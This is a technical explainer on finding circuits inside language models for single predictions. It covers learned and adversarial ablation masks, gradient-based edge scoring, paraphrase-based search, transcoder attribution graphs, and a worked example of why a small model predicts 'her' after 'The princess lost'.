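- If r is random, drawn anew for each subcomponent at every training step, the circuit has to work on average across many mixtures of partly present subcomponents.
- If an adversary sets r, the circuit has to work for the most damaging mixture that the adversary can find.

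The adversary is a second optimization that raises the loss by projected gradient ascent. It moves each r in the direction that increases the loss, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Take the circuit that keeps only A, with the squared error of the output as its loss:

loss = (5r_B − 3r_C − 2r_D)²

B, C and D start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25. One step of size 0.1 changes the values to 1, 0.2 and 0.3 and raises the loss to 14.4. Another step changes them to 1, 0 and 0 and raises the loss to its maximum of 25.

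| Components kept | Loss with r = 0 | Average loss with random r | Loss with adversarial r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.17 | 25 |
| A and B | 25 | 7.33 | 25 |
| B, C and D | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 per component, the best circuit is A alone if r is zero, but all four components if r is random or adversarial. Hard-concrete masks are also random, but they still allow cancellation as the search settles, because the masks of removed components become exactly zero in almost every draw.

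A circuit that works for every r keeps working when a researcher adds components to it. If the circuits for "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" both have this property, a researcher can merge them, and the merged circuit still makes both predictions. Without this property, even adding a component that matters can ruin the result. For example, adding B to the circuit containing only A changes the output from 1 to 6.

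Random values of r solve the four-component example but are often too weak for a real model. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks only, an adversary could still find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Such masks are rare among random draws, so they hardly affect the average loss. For single prompts, the researchers therefore give equal weight to a random and an adversarial loss, with four adversarial steps per update. On the princess prompt, this leaves 150 subcomponents, compared with six when r is zero (see the worked example).

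### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary can also make a sound circuit fail. Models may contain more mechanisms than neurons, and the unused ones still add a little interference. Suppose that 100 irrelevant components each change a logit difference by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward. Their effects cancel, and random values of r typically shift the logit difference by only about 0.3. An adversary that keeps the 50 upward contributions and removes the 50 downward ones shifts it by 5.

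The arithmetic is the same as for B, C and D, except that each component now has a tiny effect on its own. No sharp line separates the two cases. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that such mechanisms, though treated as unused, are slightly involved in the output, but they consider a much shorter description worth the small loss in accuracy.

Whole-model decomposition makes the adversary reuse its values of r across many texts. Interference varies from text to text, so values tuned to one text do little harm on others, whereas a systematic flaw affects many texts at once. This isn't possible with only one prompt, so the adversary instead controls only the subcomponents that the original decomposition marks as important for predicting some part of the prompt, and the others get random values. On average, only about 2% of the subcomponents in use across the model are important at any one position,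 so this leaves the adversary much less noise to exploit. The drawback is that the search can't recover from mistakes in the original decomposition, because a subcomponent that starts with a causal importance of zero stays at zero.

The number of steps also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their full decomposition on 128 texts with adversaries of increasing strength:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the full model |
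|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology wants its behavior on other subjects to stay the same, and is unlikely to choose by chance a mask that exploits the noise in one particular text. Until there is a better standard, a claim that a circuit survives adversarial ablation means little without the number and size of the steps and a list of the components the adversary controlled.

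The test also becomes stricter as the components get smaller, because splitting one component into two gives the adversary two values to set instead of one. A circuit could pass the test with whole components and fail it with rank-one pieces.

### Normalization and the shrinking residual stream

Removing components usually makes the residual stream smaller. The model divides the stream by its size before the final matrix, and this normalization scales up the output of the remaining components. A few components can then have a much larger effect than they have in the full model.

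Suppose the residual stream has a length of 1 in the direction that favors "her" over "his" and a length of 10 in all other directions combined. Normalization divides both by the total length, and the final matrix multiplies the part that favors "her" by 20 to give the logit difference. The last column gives the probability of "her" when "his" is the only alternative.

| | Toward "her" | Other directions | Toward "her" after normalization | Logit difference | Probability of "her" |
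|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Circuit | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 5.7 | 0.997 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The circuit supplies only 30% of the full model's support for "her" but is much more confident, and cross-entropy on the target rewards this. KL penalizes the excess confidence, but a circuit could still score well with too little support for "her". For example, a circuit with lengths of 0.1 and 1 would match the full model's logit difference exactly with only a tenth of the full model's support.

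The obvious fix is to freeze the normalization. The researcher runs the full model on the same prompt, records the number each normalization step divides by, and reuses those numbers when running the circuit.

A February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' sparse-model work, done in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested this fix and compared zero ablation with mean ablation. It used small models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a period.

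Zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in nearly every comparison. Matching "he" or "she" to a name took about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. The replication used zero ablation from then on, but its author later concluded that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The normalization loophole may explain part of the difference, since zero ablation also removes a component's average output, which probably shrinks the residual stream further. The replication didn't test this.

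The residual stream before the final normalization was smaller in magnitude in the circuits than in the full models. Freezing the normalization led to much larger circuits at the same loss, as expected if the smaller circuits had relied on rescaling.

Freezing had mixed effects on generalization. In the task with two names, a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", for Leo. The search used only prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the gender opposite to Mia's. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules. On these prompts, freezing improved the circuits from a model with a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions but worsened those from a model with 1,024 dimensions. Each result covers 100 searches with different random seeds, but all the searches for a given model used the same tuned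 settings, which may by chance have suited one model better than the other.

Partial removal also counters the loophole, even without frozen normalization. When r is close to 1, the removed components return and the residual stream regains most of its original size. A circuit that depends on a small residual stream then loses its advantage, so a search with an adversary is more likely to reject it.

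## Scoring components by their effect on the target

A researcher can score each component by its effect on the target and keep the highest-scoring ones, instead of learning a mask. The choice of loss matters as much as it does there, because the method scores components by measuring or differentiating the loss. A threshold or a fixed number of components replaces the sparsity penalty.

### Testing edges one at a time

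ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, measures effects directly:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store all its activity. Start with a circuit that contains every edge.
2. Go through the heads and MLP blocks in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each one, take its incoming edges in turn. Replace the edge's activity with the stored value and compute the KL divergence from the full model.
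4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ since the previous version of the circuit, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

Because the algorithm works backward, it removes irrelevant parts completely. Once it has removed all of a head's outgoing edges, nothing that enters the head can affect the output, so it removes the incoming edges too.

The threshold works much like λ in a learned-mask search, since every removal lowers the sum of KL and τ times the number of edges. ACDC also handles two interchangeable components, because it tests the second after removing the first. But it never retests an edge it has kept. Small increases in KL can also add up. With τ = 0.001, the algorithm could remove 30,000 edges that each raise KL by 0.0001 nats, for a total of 3 nats.

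On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The algorithm tests a node's incoming edges in an arbitrary order, and that order can affect the result.

The main drawback is speed, since every edge needs its own test. Wu and Barez timed ACDC on a single indirect object identification prompt in GPT-2 Large, and it took about five hours on a data-center GPU. Gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds.

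### Estimating all the effects from a gradient

A single backward pass through the model gives the slope of the target with respect to every activity. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2024, uses these slopes to score all edges at once:

score = (original activity − replacement activity) · slope of the target

The activities are vectors, so the dot is a dot product. The score estimates how much replacing that edge's activity would lower the target. The method needs one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

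The estimate is exact only if the target changes in a straight line as the activity moves from one value to the other. A softmax breaks this assumption when it is saturated, meaning that one option already has nearly all the weight. Suppose that a head chooses between attending to "princess" and attending to "The", and that full attention to "princess" adds 4 to the logit difference between "her" and "his". An earlier component, A, raises the attention score of "princess" by 8 on the original prompt and by 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The attention weight on "princess" is then:

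exp(8) / (exp(8) + 1) = 0.9997

Replacing A's activity lowers this weight to 0.5, so the logit difference falls by 2. But the softmax is almost flat at a weight of 0.9997, with a slope of 0.9997 × 0.000335, or about 0.000335. This gives A a score of 8 × 4 × 0.000335 = 0.011. A component B that adds 0.1 directly to the logit difference gets a score of 0.1 and ranks above A, although A's real effect is 20 times as large.

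Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. The method blends the token embeddings of the prompts in m equal steps, ending at the original prompt, and computes the slope at each step:

score = (original activity − replacement activity) · average slope over the m blends

With m = 1, this is the plain gradient score. If blending the prompts changes A's contribution evenly from 0 to 8 and leaves the rest of the example alone, the scores are:

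| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True drop in the logit difference | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 steps | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.80 | 0.10 |

Four steps are enough to correct the ranking. In a real model, the result is still an approximation no matter how many steps are used, because internal activity changes unevenly even though the embeddings change evenly.

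Averaging also makes KL usable as the target. The gradient of KL is zero at the full model's output, but with integrated gradients this affects only the last of the m steps. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists slow runtimes, approximation errors, and the need for non-zero gradients as weaknesses of existing methods, and proposes contextual decomposition as an alternative to patching and its approximations.

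After scoring, the simplest way to build a circuit is to take the N edges with the highest scores. Some of these edges may have no path to the logits, because the component they feed has no outgoing edge in the circuit. A second procedure avoids this by starting at the logits and adding only edges that feed a component already in the circuit. Wu and Barez found that the two procedures gave similarly faithful circuits on three tasks in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, selecting the top 100,000 took less than a tenth of a second, while the second procedure took more than four minutes.

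### Why the scores are less reliable on one prompt

Wu and Barez compared the two kinds of circuit on indirect object identification, giving each 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. They scored the edges with integrated gradients. The single-prompt circuits recovered an average of less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts, while the task circuit recovered about 65% on the whole dataset. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a task circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others can still have a good total. Even so, it is surprising that circuits built for one prompt do so poorly on that prompt.

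One of the two reasons Wu and Barez give is noise in the gradients. An edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a non-zero gradient, and there are far more irrelevant edges than relevant ones. If 1% of 32,000 irrelevant edges get a high score by chance, they fill 320 of the 1,000 places in the circuit. This noise affects a task circuit less because its scores are averaged over many prompts.

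The other reason is that the scores don't account for how edges combine. Gradient methods compute all the scores with every edge in place, so two interchangeable edges can both score near zero and be left out of the circuit.

More integration steps don't help with either problem, because they only refine the estimate for each edge on its own. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Wu and Barez used up to 1,000 steps without finding better circuits. With their usual 20 steps, the method's circuits beat a random selection of edges only once they included about 100,000 edges, or 26% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

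### Best-of-N search over paraphrases

Wu and Barez noticed that when scores from a prompt gave a poor circuit, scores from a paraphrase of it sometimes gave a good circuit for the original prompt. They turned this into a search method called best-of-N:

1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score all edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase, using integrated gradients.
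3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Run every circuit on the original prompt and keep the one that comes closest to the full model.

For MMLU, GPT-4o rewrote the question and left the answer options unchanged. For sums and products, the researchers reordered the numbers. For indirect object identification, they used other prompts from the dataset. These contain different names, so they are not paraphrases in the ordinary sense.

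The MMLU counterfactual kept the options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The resulting circuits therefore explain how the model connects the question with the options. Wu and Barez contrast this with an earlier benchmark that changed the option labels from letters to numbers and mostly finds edges used to match labels.

Each circuit received a score from 0 to 1 that compares its logit difference with the full model's (the section after next gives the formula). On MMLU, best-of-N reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. Scoring edges on the original prompt alone required about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well. Averaging edge scores over the prompt and its paraphrases was no better than using the prompt alone, perhaps because averaging also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. In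 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-N reached a score of 0.4 with 5,000 edges, which using the original prompt alone did not reach even with 300,000.

However, Wu and Barez choose the best-of-N winner by the same score they then report, on the same prompt. The best of several noisy scores is usually higher than a typical one, even if no candidate is truly better than the others. If ten circuits had random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would average 0.5, but the best score would average 0.91. For the same reason, adding paraphrases can raise the reported score but not lower it.

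A control experiment shows that selection alone doesn't explain the result. When Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits for each astronomy question and kept the best, the score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Adding random noise to the original scores and randomly swapping 10% or 30% of the edges each produced some small, faithful circuits, but did less well than paraphrasing. These controls don't rule out a milder form of overfitting, in which all ten candidates are roughly right and the chosen one's errors happen to cancel on this prompt. Running the chosen circuit on a paraphrase not used in the search would test for this.

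Wu and Barez also argue that the candidates are variants of one mechanism. For a randomly chosen indirect object identification prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges: the task circuit, the circuit from the original prompt, and circuits from five other prompts. All seven shared 66 edges. Two random circuits of this size would share about eight, and seven would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so scoring that prompt alone would have missed them. The overlap is good evidence for a common core, but the core makes up only 13% of each circuit. It also can't explain why one candidate scores higher than another, since all the candidates contain it.

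An experiment on gender bias in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The doctor said that", gives better evidence that the best circuits' scores are not just luck. For each of 32 prompts, Wu and Barez took the best and worst of ten circuits, identified learned features related to gender in each, and set those features to zero. This reduced the logit difference between "he" and "she" by an average of 0.81 for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The search had not used this measure to select circuits. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large for the best circuits. But zeroing their features lowered the difference in probability by only 0.063, from 0.542, so those features account for a small part of the bias.

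### Searching for several minimal circuits

Best-of-N returns one circuit, although several may each be enough to reproduce a prediction. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for all the minimal ones. A policy proposes a group of circuits, and a test accepts or rejects each. An accepted circuit receives credit only for what it adds to the group, so duplicates and circuits that contain a smaller accepted one receive none. Removing an unnecessary component from an accepted circuit multiplies the circuit's basic value by 1.43.

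This reasoning assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which is false when removals cancel each other. Tsui and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard in their language-model experiment and call a circuit minimal if removing any one of its components makes it fail the test.

Across ten MMLU subjects in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the search found an average of 8.9 minimal circuits per subject. A circuit passed the test if its KL divergence from the full model was less than 20% of the divergence with every component replaced. For one subject, 14 circuits with a median size of 55 components used 189 different components in total, and only seven appeared in all 14. A researcher who found just one of these circuits could not tell that most of its components were replaceable.

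On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits removed only 38% of the divergence, compared with at least 80% on the questions used for the search. A greedy search in the style of ACDC reached 42% on new questions but returned only one circuit per subject. Every other method, including edge attribution patching, stayed at or below 15%. Directly testing whole circuits worked much better than ranking components, though both searches partly overfitted to the questions they used. These are task circuits, and a search on a single prompt would have even less protection against overfitting.

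### Attribution graphs

Edges between attention heads and MLP blocks show where information flows but not what it represents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead traces single predictions through learned features. Its attribution graphs show which features were active on a prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output.

The method first needs a replacement model, in which a second network takes over the work of the MLP blocks. This network is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

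MLP output at layer k ≈ Σ (feature activity × the feature's output vector for layer k), summed over all features at layers up to k

Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a sparsity penalty on active features. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features, an average of 88 of which are active per token. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

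Training a transcoder takes far more compute than any search on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, though the same transcoder can then be used for any number of prompts.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular prediction, so researchers adjust it to the prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the numbers it uses to normalize the residual stream, and hold both fixed in the replacement model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP block's. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

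The next choice is which output tokens to explain. The open-source library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It can also start from a logit difference. The choice matters for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model continues with "basketball" at 65% probability. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports, including football. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" through features related to basketball, and it raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Tracing the difference between the two logits would cancel whatever the first path adds equally to both.

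From each output token the method works backward. Because the attention weights and normalization are fixed and the transcoder bridges the MLP blocks, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × its weight on the later one

If a feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature, it contributes 1.5 to that later feature. One backward pass from a node gives all the contributions to it, and repeating this for each active feature builds the full graph. Each contribution is again a slope times an activity, but here it is exact within the adjusted model, because holding the attention weights fixed removes the saturated softmax.

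### Pruning by share of influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every contribution and rescale the inputs of each node to sum to one. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is one node's share of another's input. The influence along all paths of any length is then:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

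where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence on the prediction is its total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a feature for female people adds 3 to the logit of "her" and a feature for royalty subtracts 1. The first feature gets half its input from the embedding of "princess" and half from an error term, while the second gets all its input from that embedding.

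| Node | Influence on "her" | Cumulative share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Female feature | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| "princess" | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 | 68.8% |
| Error term | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 87.5% |
| Royalty feature | 0.25 | 100% |

The pruning algorithm keeps nodes from the top of this list as long as their cumulative share stays within a threshold, 80% by default. In the example, it keeps the female feature and "princess". A second step prunes the remaining edges similarly, with a 98% threshold. Because the algorithm ignores signs, a feature that lowers the target counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. This preserves pairs of contributions that cancel, which a sum of signed scores would hide.

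Ameisen and colleagues measure what a graph leaves out with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms. For a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too. On a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", this gave:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
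| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores don't show whether the remaining nodes would produce the prediction on their own, since the method never runs the pruned graph as a circuit.

Error terms are themselves nodes in the graph, but they have no inputs, so the trace stops there. This does little harm if the error terms have little influence. But when Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request.

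Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs also don't show why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts where choosing what to attend to is central to the computation. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the prediction depends on their being suppressed.

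### How transcoders can misrepresent the computation

The adjusted model reproduces the original's output by construction, so a matching output is no evidence that it works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the activity of features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. In a broader test, they made the same changes in both models. The effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

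*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, tests a transcoder on a small model that computes logical functions in a known way. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, which reproduced the model's behavior but hid the intermediate steps. The paper also found that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use can favor a transcoder that leaves out a step of the original model's computation. Each active feature adds tanh(c × length × activity), where c is a constant and length is the combined length of the feature's output vectors for all layers. For example, the original model might compute something in layer 1 and use it to compute something else in layer 2. A transcoder can represent this with two features, each writing a vector of length 1 to its own layer. If c times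 the activity is 1 for each feature, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. But if layer 2's output is predictable from layer 1's input, a single feature in layer 1 with the same activity can write both vectors. Their combined length is √2, so the penalty falls to tanh(√2) = 0.89. The reconstruction is equally good, but the graph no longer shows the second step.

Ameisen and colleagues present shorter paths as one of the main advantages of cross-layer transcoders, since people can follow them more easily. Their cross-layer transcoders had an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover one layer. They also acknowledge that the shorter graph can misrepresent the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer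 version showed none of this, so its graph is wrong about the mechanism if the original model does work that way.

It is still unclear how often this happens in language models. The 2026 paper offers preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behavior. The problem can also occur with transcoders that aren't cross-layer. A toy example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, shows that a transcoder for a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of a number can reach the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's.

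In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

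## A worked example: why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost"

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trace a prediction through pieces of the model's own weights, whereas attribution graphs built with transcoders trace it through the features of a second network. Their main example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Their search for the circuit behind this prediction returned 150 subcomponents with an adversary and six without one.

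### Splitting the weights

The model is a transformer with 67 million parameters and four layers, numbered 0 to 3, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the Pile. Their method applies to the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, six per layer, which hold about 28 million parameters. It leaves the embedding and the final matrix unchanged. In each layer, the query and key matrices determine which positions the attention heads attend to, the value matrix determines what information they take from those positions, and the attention output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. In the MLP block, an "up" matrix computes the neurons' inputs and a "down" matrix writes their output to the residual stream.

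The method rewrites every matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices and a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each rank-one matrix is a subcomponent. Given an input vector x, it computes the dot product v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output, so v is the direction it reads and u is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that share the same dimensions. The value matrices, for example, are 768 by 768 but get 1,024 subcomponents each. The whole model gets 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 end up in use.

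A separate network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at every position, as a value from 0 to 1, from the activations that enter all 24 matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model has. The subcomponents and this network train together for 400,000 steps under both random and adversarial masks, with an extra penalty that keeps the remainder small.

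The result only approximates the model. On new text, the full model has an average cross-entropy of 2.71 nats. This rises to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 with the importances themselves as masks, a level the full model reached after 9.4% of its training compute.

Decomposing the model on only the sentence of interest may give a small circuit that no longer describes the original model. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 small with just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Some in the first MLP block were specific to one athlete's name, and suppressing those made the right sport much less likely. But they warn that a decomposition trained on so little text can write new computation into weights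 that the text doesn't use. To discourage this, they added losses that replace only some layers at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues learn the subcomponents from general text and then hold them fixed, so the search on a single prompt can only select from existing subcomponents.

### The search on one prompt

The second optimization works as follows:

1. Run the sentence through the model and the importance network, which gives every subcomponent an importance at every position.
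2. Keep as candidates only the subcomponents whose importance is above zero at a given position. A subcomponent that is important at two positions counts as two candidates. At the average rate of 205 per position, the three positions up to "lost" would supply about 600.
3. Give each candidate an adjustable importance that starts at the network's estimate. Hold everything else fixed, including the model's weights, and leave the importance of all other subcomponents at zero.
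4. At every step, draw one set of masks at random and let an adversary find another set with four steps of gradient ascent of size 1. The adversary controls only the candidates.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on "her" at "lost" for both sets of masks, and adjust the importances to lower the total loss.
6. After 2,000 steps, keep the candidates whose importance is still above zero.

The total loss is:

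0.5 × loss with random masks + 0.5 × loss with adversarial masks + 0.09 × penalty

The penalty raises each importance to the power 0.3, adds up the results, and divides by the number of tokens. The sentence has six tokens, so by this formula a fully important subcomponent adds 0.09 / 6 = 0.015 nats. To stay in the circuit, it has to raise the probability of "her" by about 1.5%, averaged (on a log scale) over the two kinds of masks.

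Bushnaq and colleagues mention KL divergence at the target position as an alternative loss, for cases where the whole distribution is of interest.

The version without an adversary also drops the random masks and uses the importances themselves as masks, so everything outside the circuit is set to zero. That run used a penalty coefficient of 1.0, with the same exponent and number of steps.

| | Adversarial search | Plain search |
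|---|---|---|
| Masks during the search | Random and adversarial | The importances themselves |
| Penalty coefficient | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Subcomponents kept | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with plain masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability with random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability with adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The larger circuit's 0.443 is more fairly compared with 0.586 than with 1.000. An adversary can always switch every candidate fully on, which restores nearly the whole model, so even an ideal circuit couldn't keep "her" much above 0.586 against a perfect adversary. The larger circuit reaches about three quarters of that value. Bushnaq and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that the circuit still misses some of the relevant computation. The search had also trained against this kind of attack, so a longer attack would probably lower the 0.443 further.

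The six-part circuit fails under the same attack. Its loss on "her" is above 7.6 nats, compared with 0.81 for the larger circuit and 0.53 for the full model. Random masks don't expose this failure, and they even raise the circuit's probability of "her" from 0.895 to 0.969. They leave the other subcomponents at about half strength on average while the six stay at full strength, so the six probably outweigh the rest more than they do in the real model. A search trained with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, and the resulting circuit also failed, with a probability of "her" below 0.0005 under attack.

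### The gender pathway and the verb pathway

To see how the 150 subcomponents interact, Bushnaq and colleagues compute an attribution for each pair:

attribution = slope × activity of the earlier subcomponent × its causal importance

The slope measures how strongly the later subcomponent's activity responds to the earlier one's. Blocking the gradient through all other subcomponents limits the slope to the direct effect. Unlike in Anthropic's graphs, the attention weights aren't held fixed, so query and key subcomponents can appear in the graph. But a saturated softmax again makes their influence look too small.

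The largest positive attribution to "her" comes from a subcomponent of the attention output matrix in layer 3, the last layer. Tracing back from there gives a pathway for gender:

- At "princess", a pair of subcomponents in the MLP block of layer 0 reads the embedding of the word. The second of the pair is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them scientific.
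- A value subcomponent in layer 3 picks up this information, still at "princess".
- The attention output subcomponent writes it to the residual stream at "lost", where it raises "her".

The query and key subcomponents that direct this attention are important on almost every token. They implement general attention to the previous word, not to gendered nouns in particular. The model attends to "princess" here because it comes directly before "lost".

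The next largest attribution comes from the MLP block of layer 2, at "lost". An "up" subcomponent there responds to verbs, depending on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is fully important on the first "like" and has no importance on the second. The subcomponent draws on several verb-related subcomponents in layer 0 and feeds a "down" subcomponent that raises "her". Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pathway as promoting object pronouns. That label is doubtful, because "her" is a possessive in this sentence, and parts of the same pathway appear in the circuit for "The prince lost his crown", where "his" can't be an object pronoun. The description "a pronoun is likely after this verb" would fit both sentences.

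Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a shorter account for a general audience, presents the circuit as what the model needs to predict "her" instead of "his". The search didn't optimize for that distinction, because its loss had no contrast token. If the loss had used "his" as the contrast token, the circuit would probably have excluded most of the verb pathway, because that pathway seems to support both pronouns.

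### What the six subcomponents leave out

The six-part circuit almost exactly matches the strongest links in these two pathways. Four of its subcomponents carry gender: the pair in layer 0, the value subcomponent and the attention output subcomponent. The other two are the "up" and "down" subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the verb.

The small circuit contains no query or key subcomponents, however. Christensen and Smith point out that without active query or key subcomponents, all the attention scores are zero, so attention becomes uniform. With plain masks, the heads in layer 3 should therefore spread their attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". A third of the attention is evidently enough to pass on the gender of "princess", but on a prompt of thirty words, "princess" would get only a thirtieth. So the small circuit gets the right answer partly because the prompt is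 short, and it leaves out the step by which the model selects the previous word.

The circuit also leaves out whatever suppresses "her". According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the collapse under attack happens because the six can raise "her" but can't suppress pathways that lead to other words. This doesn't show up with plain masks because they also switch off the competing pathways. The circuit's excess confidence fits this explanation, though a smaller residual stream may also contribute.

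Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are sufficient for the prediction but far from a full account of it. They are sufficient only in the narrow sense that they produce the prediction when everything else is set to zero, which is the condition under which the search selected them. There is better evidence that the gender pathway matters. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the attention output subcomponent from the full model, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his", and this test doesn't depend on any circuit or mask. The evidence for the verb pathway is weaker, because it consists of attributions and the kinds of text in which the pathway's subcomponents are active.

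Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that all 150 subcomponents in the larger circuit probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have pruned them. That is likely for most of them, but some may have got stuck at partial values because this search used an exponent of 0.3 from the start instead of lowering it gradually. Some may also be there only to cancel noise that the adversary exploits. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to interpret the complete circuit, so it is unknown what most of the 150 do.

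### "The lady lost" and "The prince lost"

The six-part circuit seems to carry over to a similar prompt when everything else is set to zero, but much less well when random masks restore other parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues ran "The lady lost" with only those six subcomponents, at the same positions, and "her" again got a probability of 0.895. With random masks, it got only 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the princess prompt.

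For "The prince lost", the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial search, this time with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, kept 160 subcomponents. The circuit gives "his" a probability of 1.000 with plain masks and 0.998 with random masks. Under attack, the probability is 0.383, again about three quarters of the full model's value.

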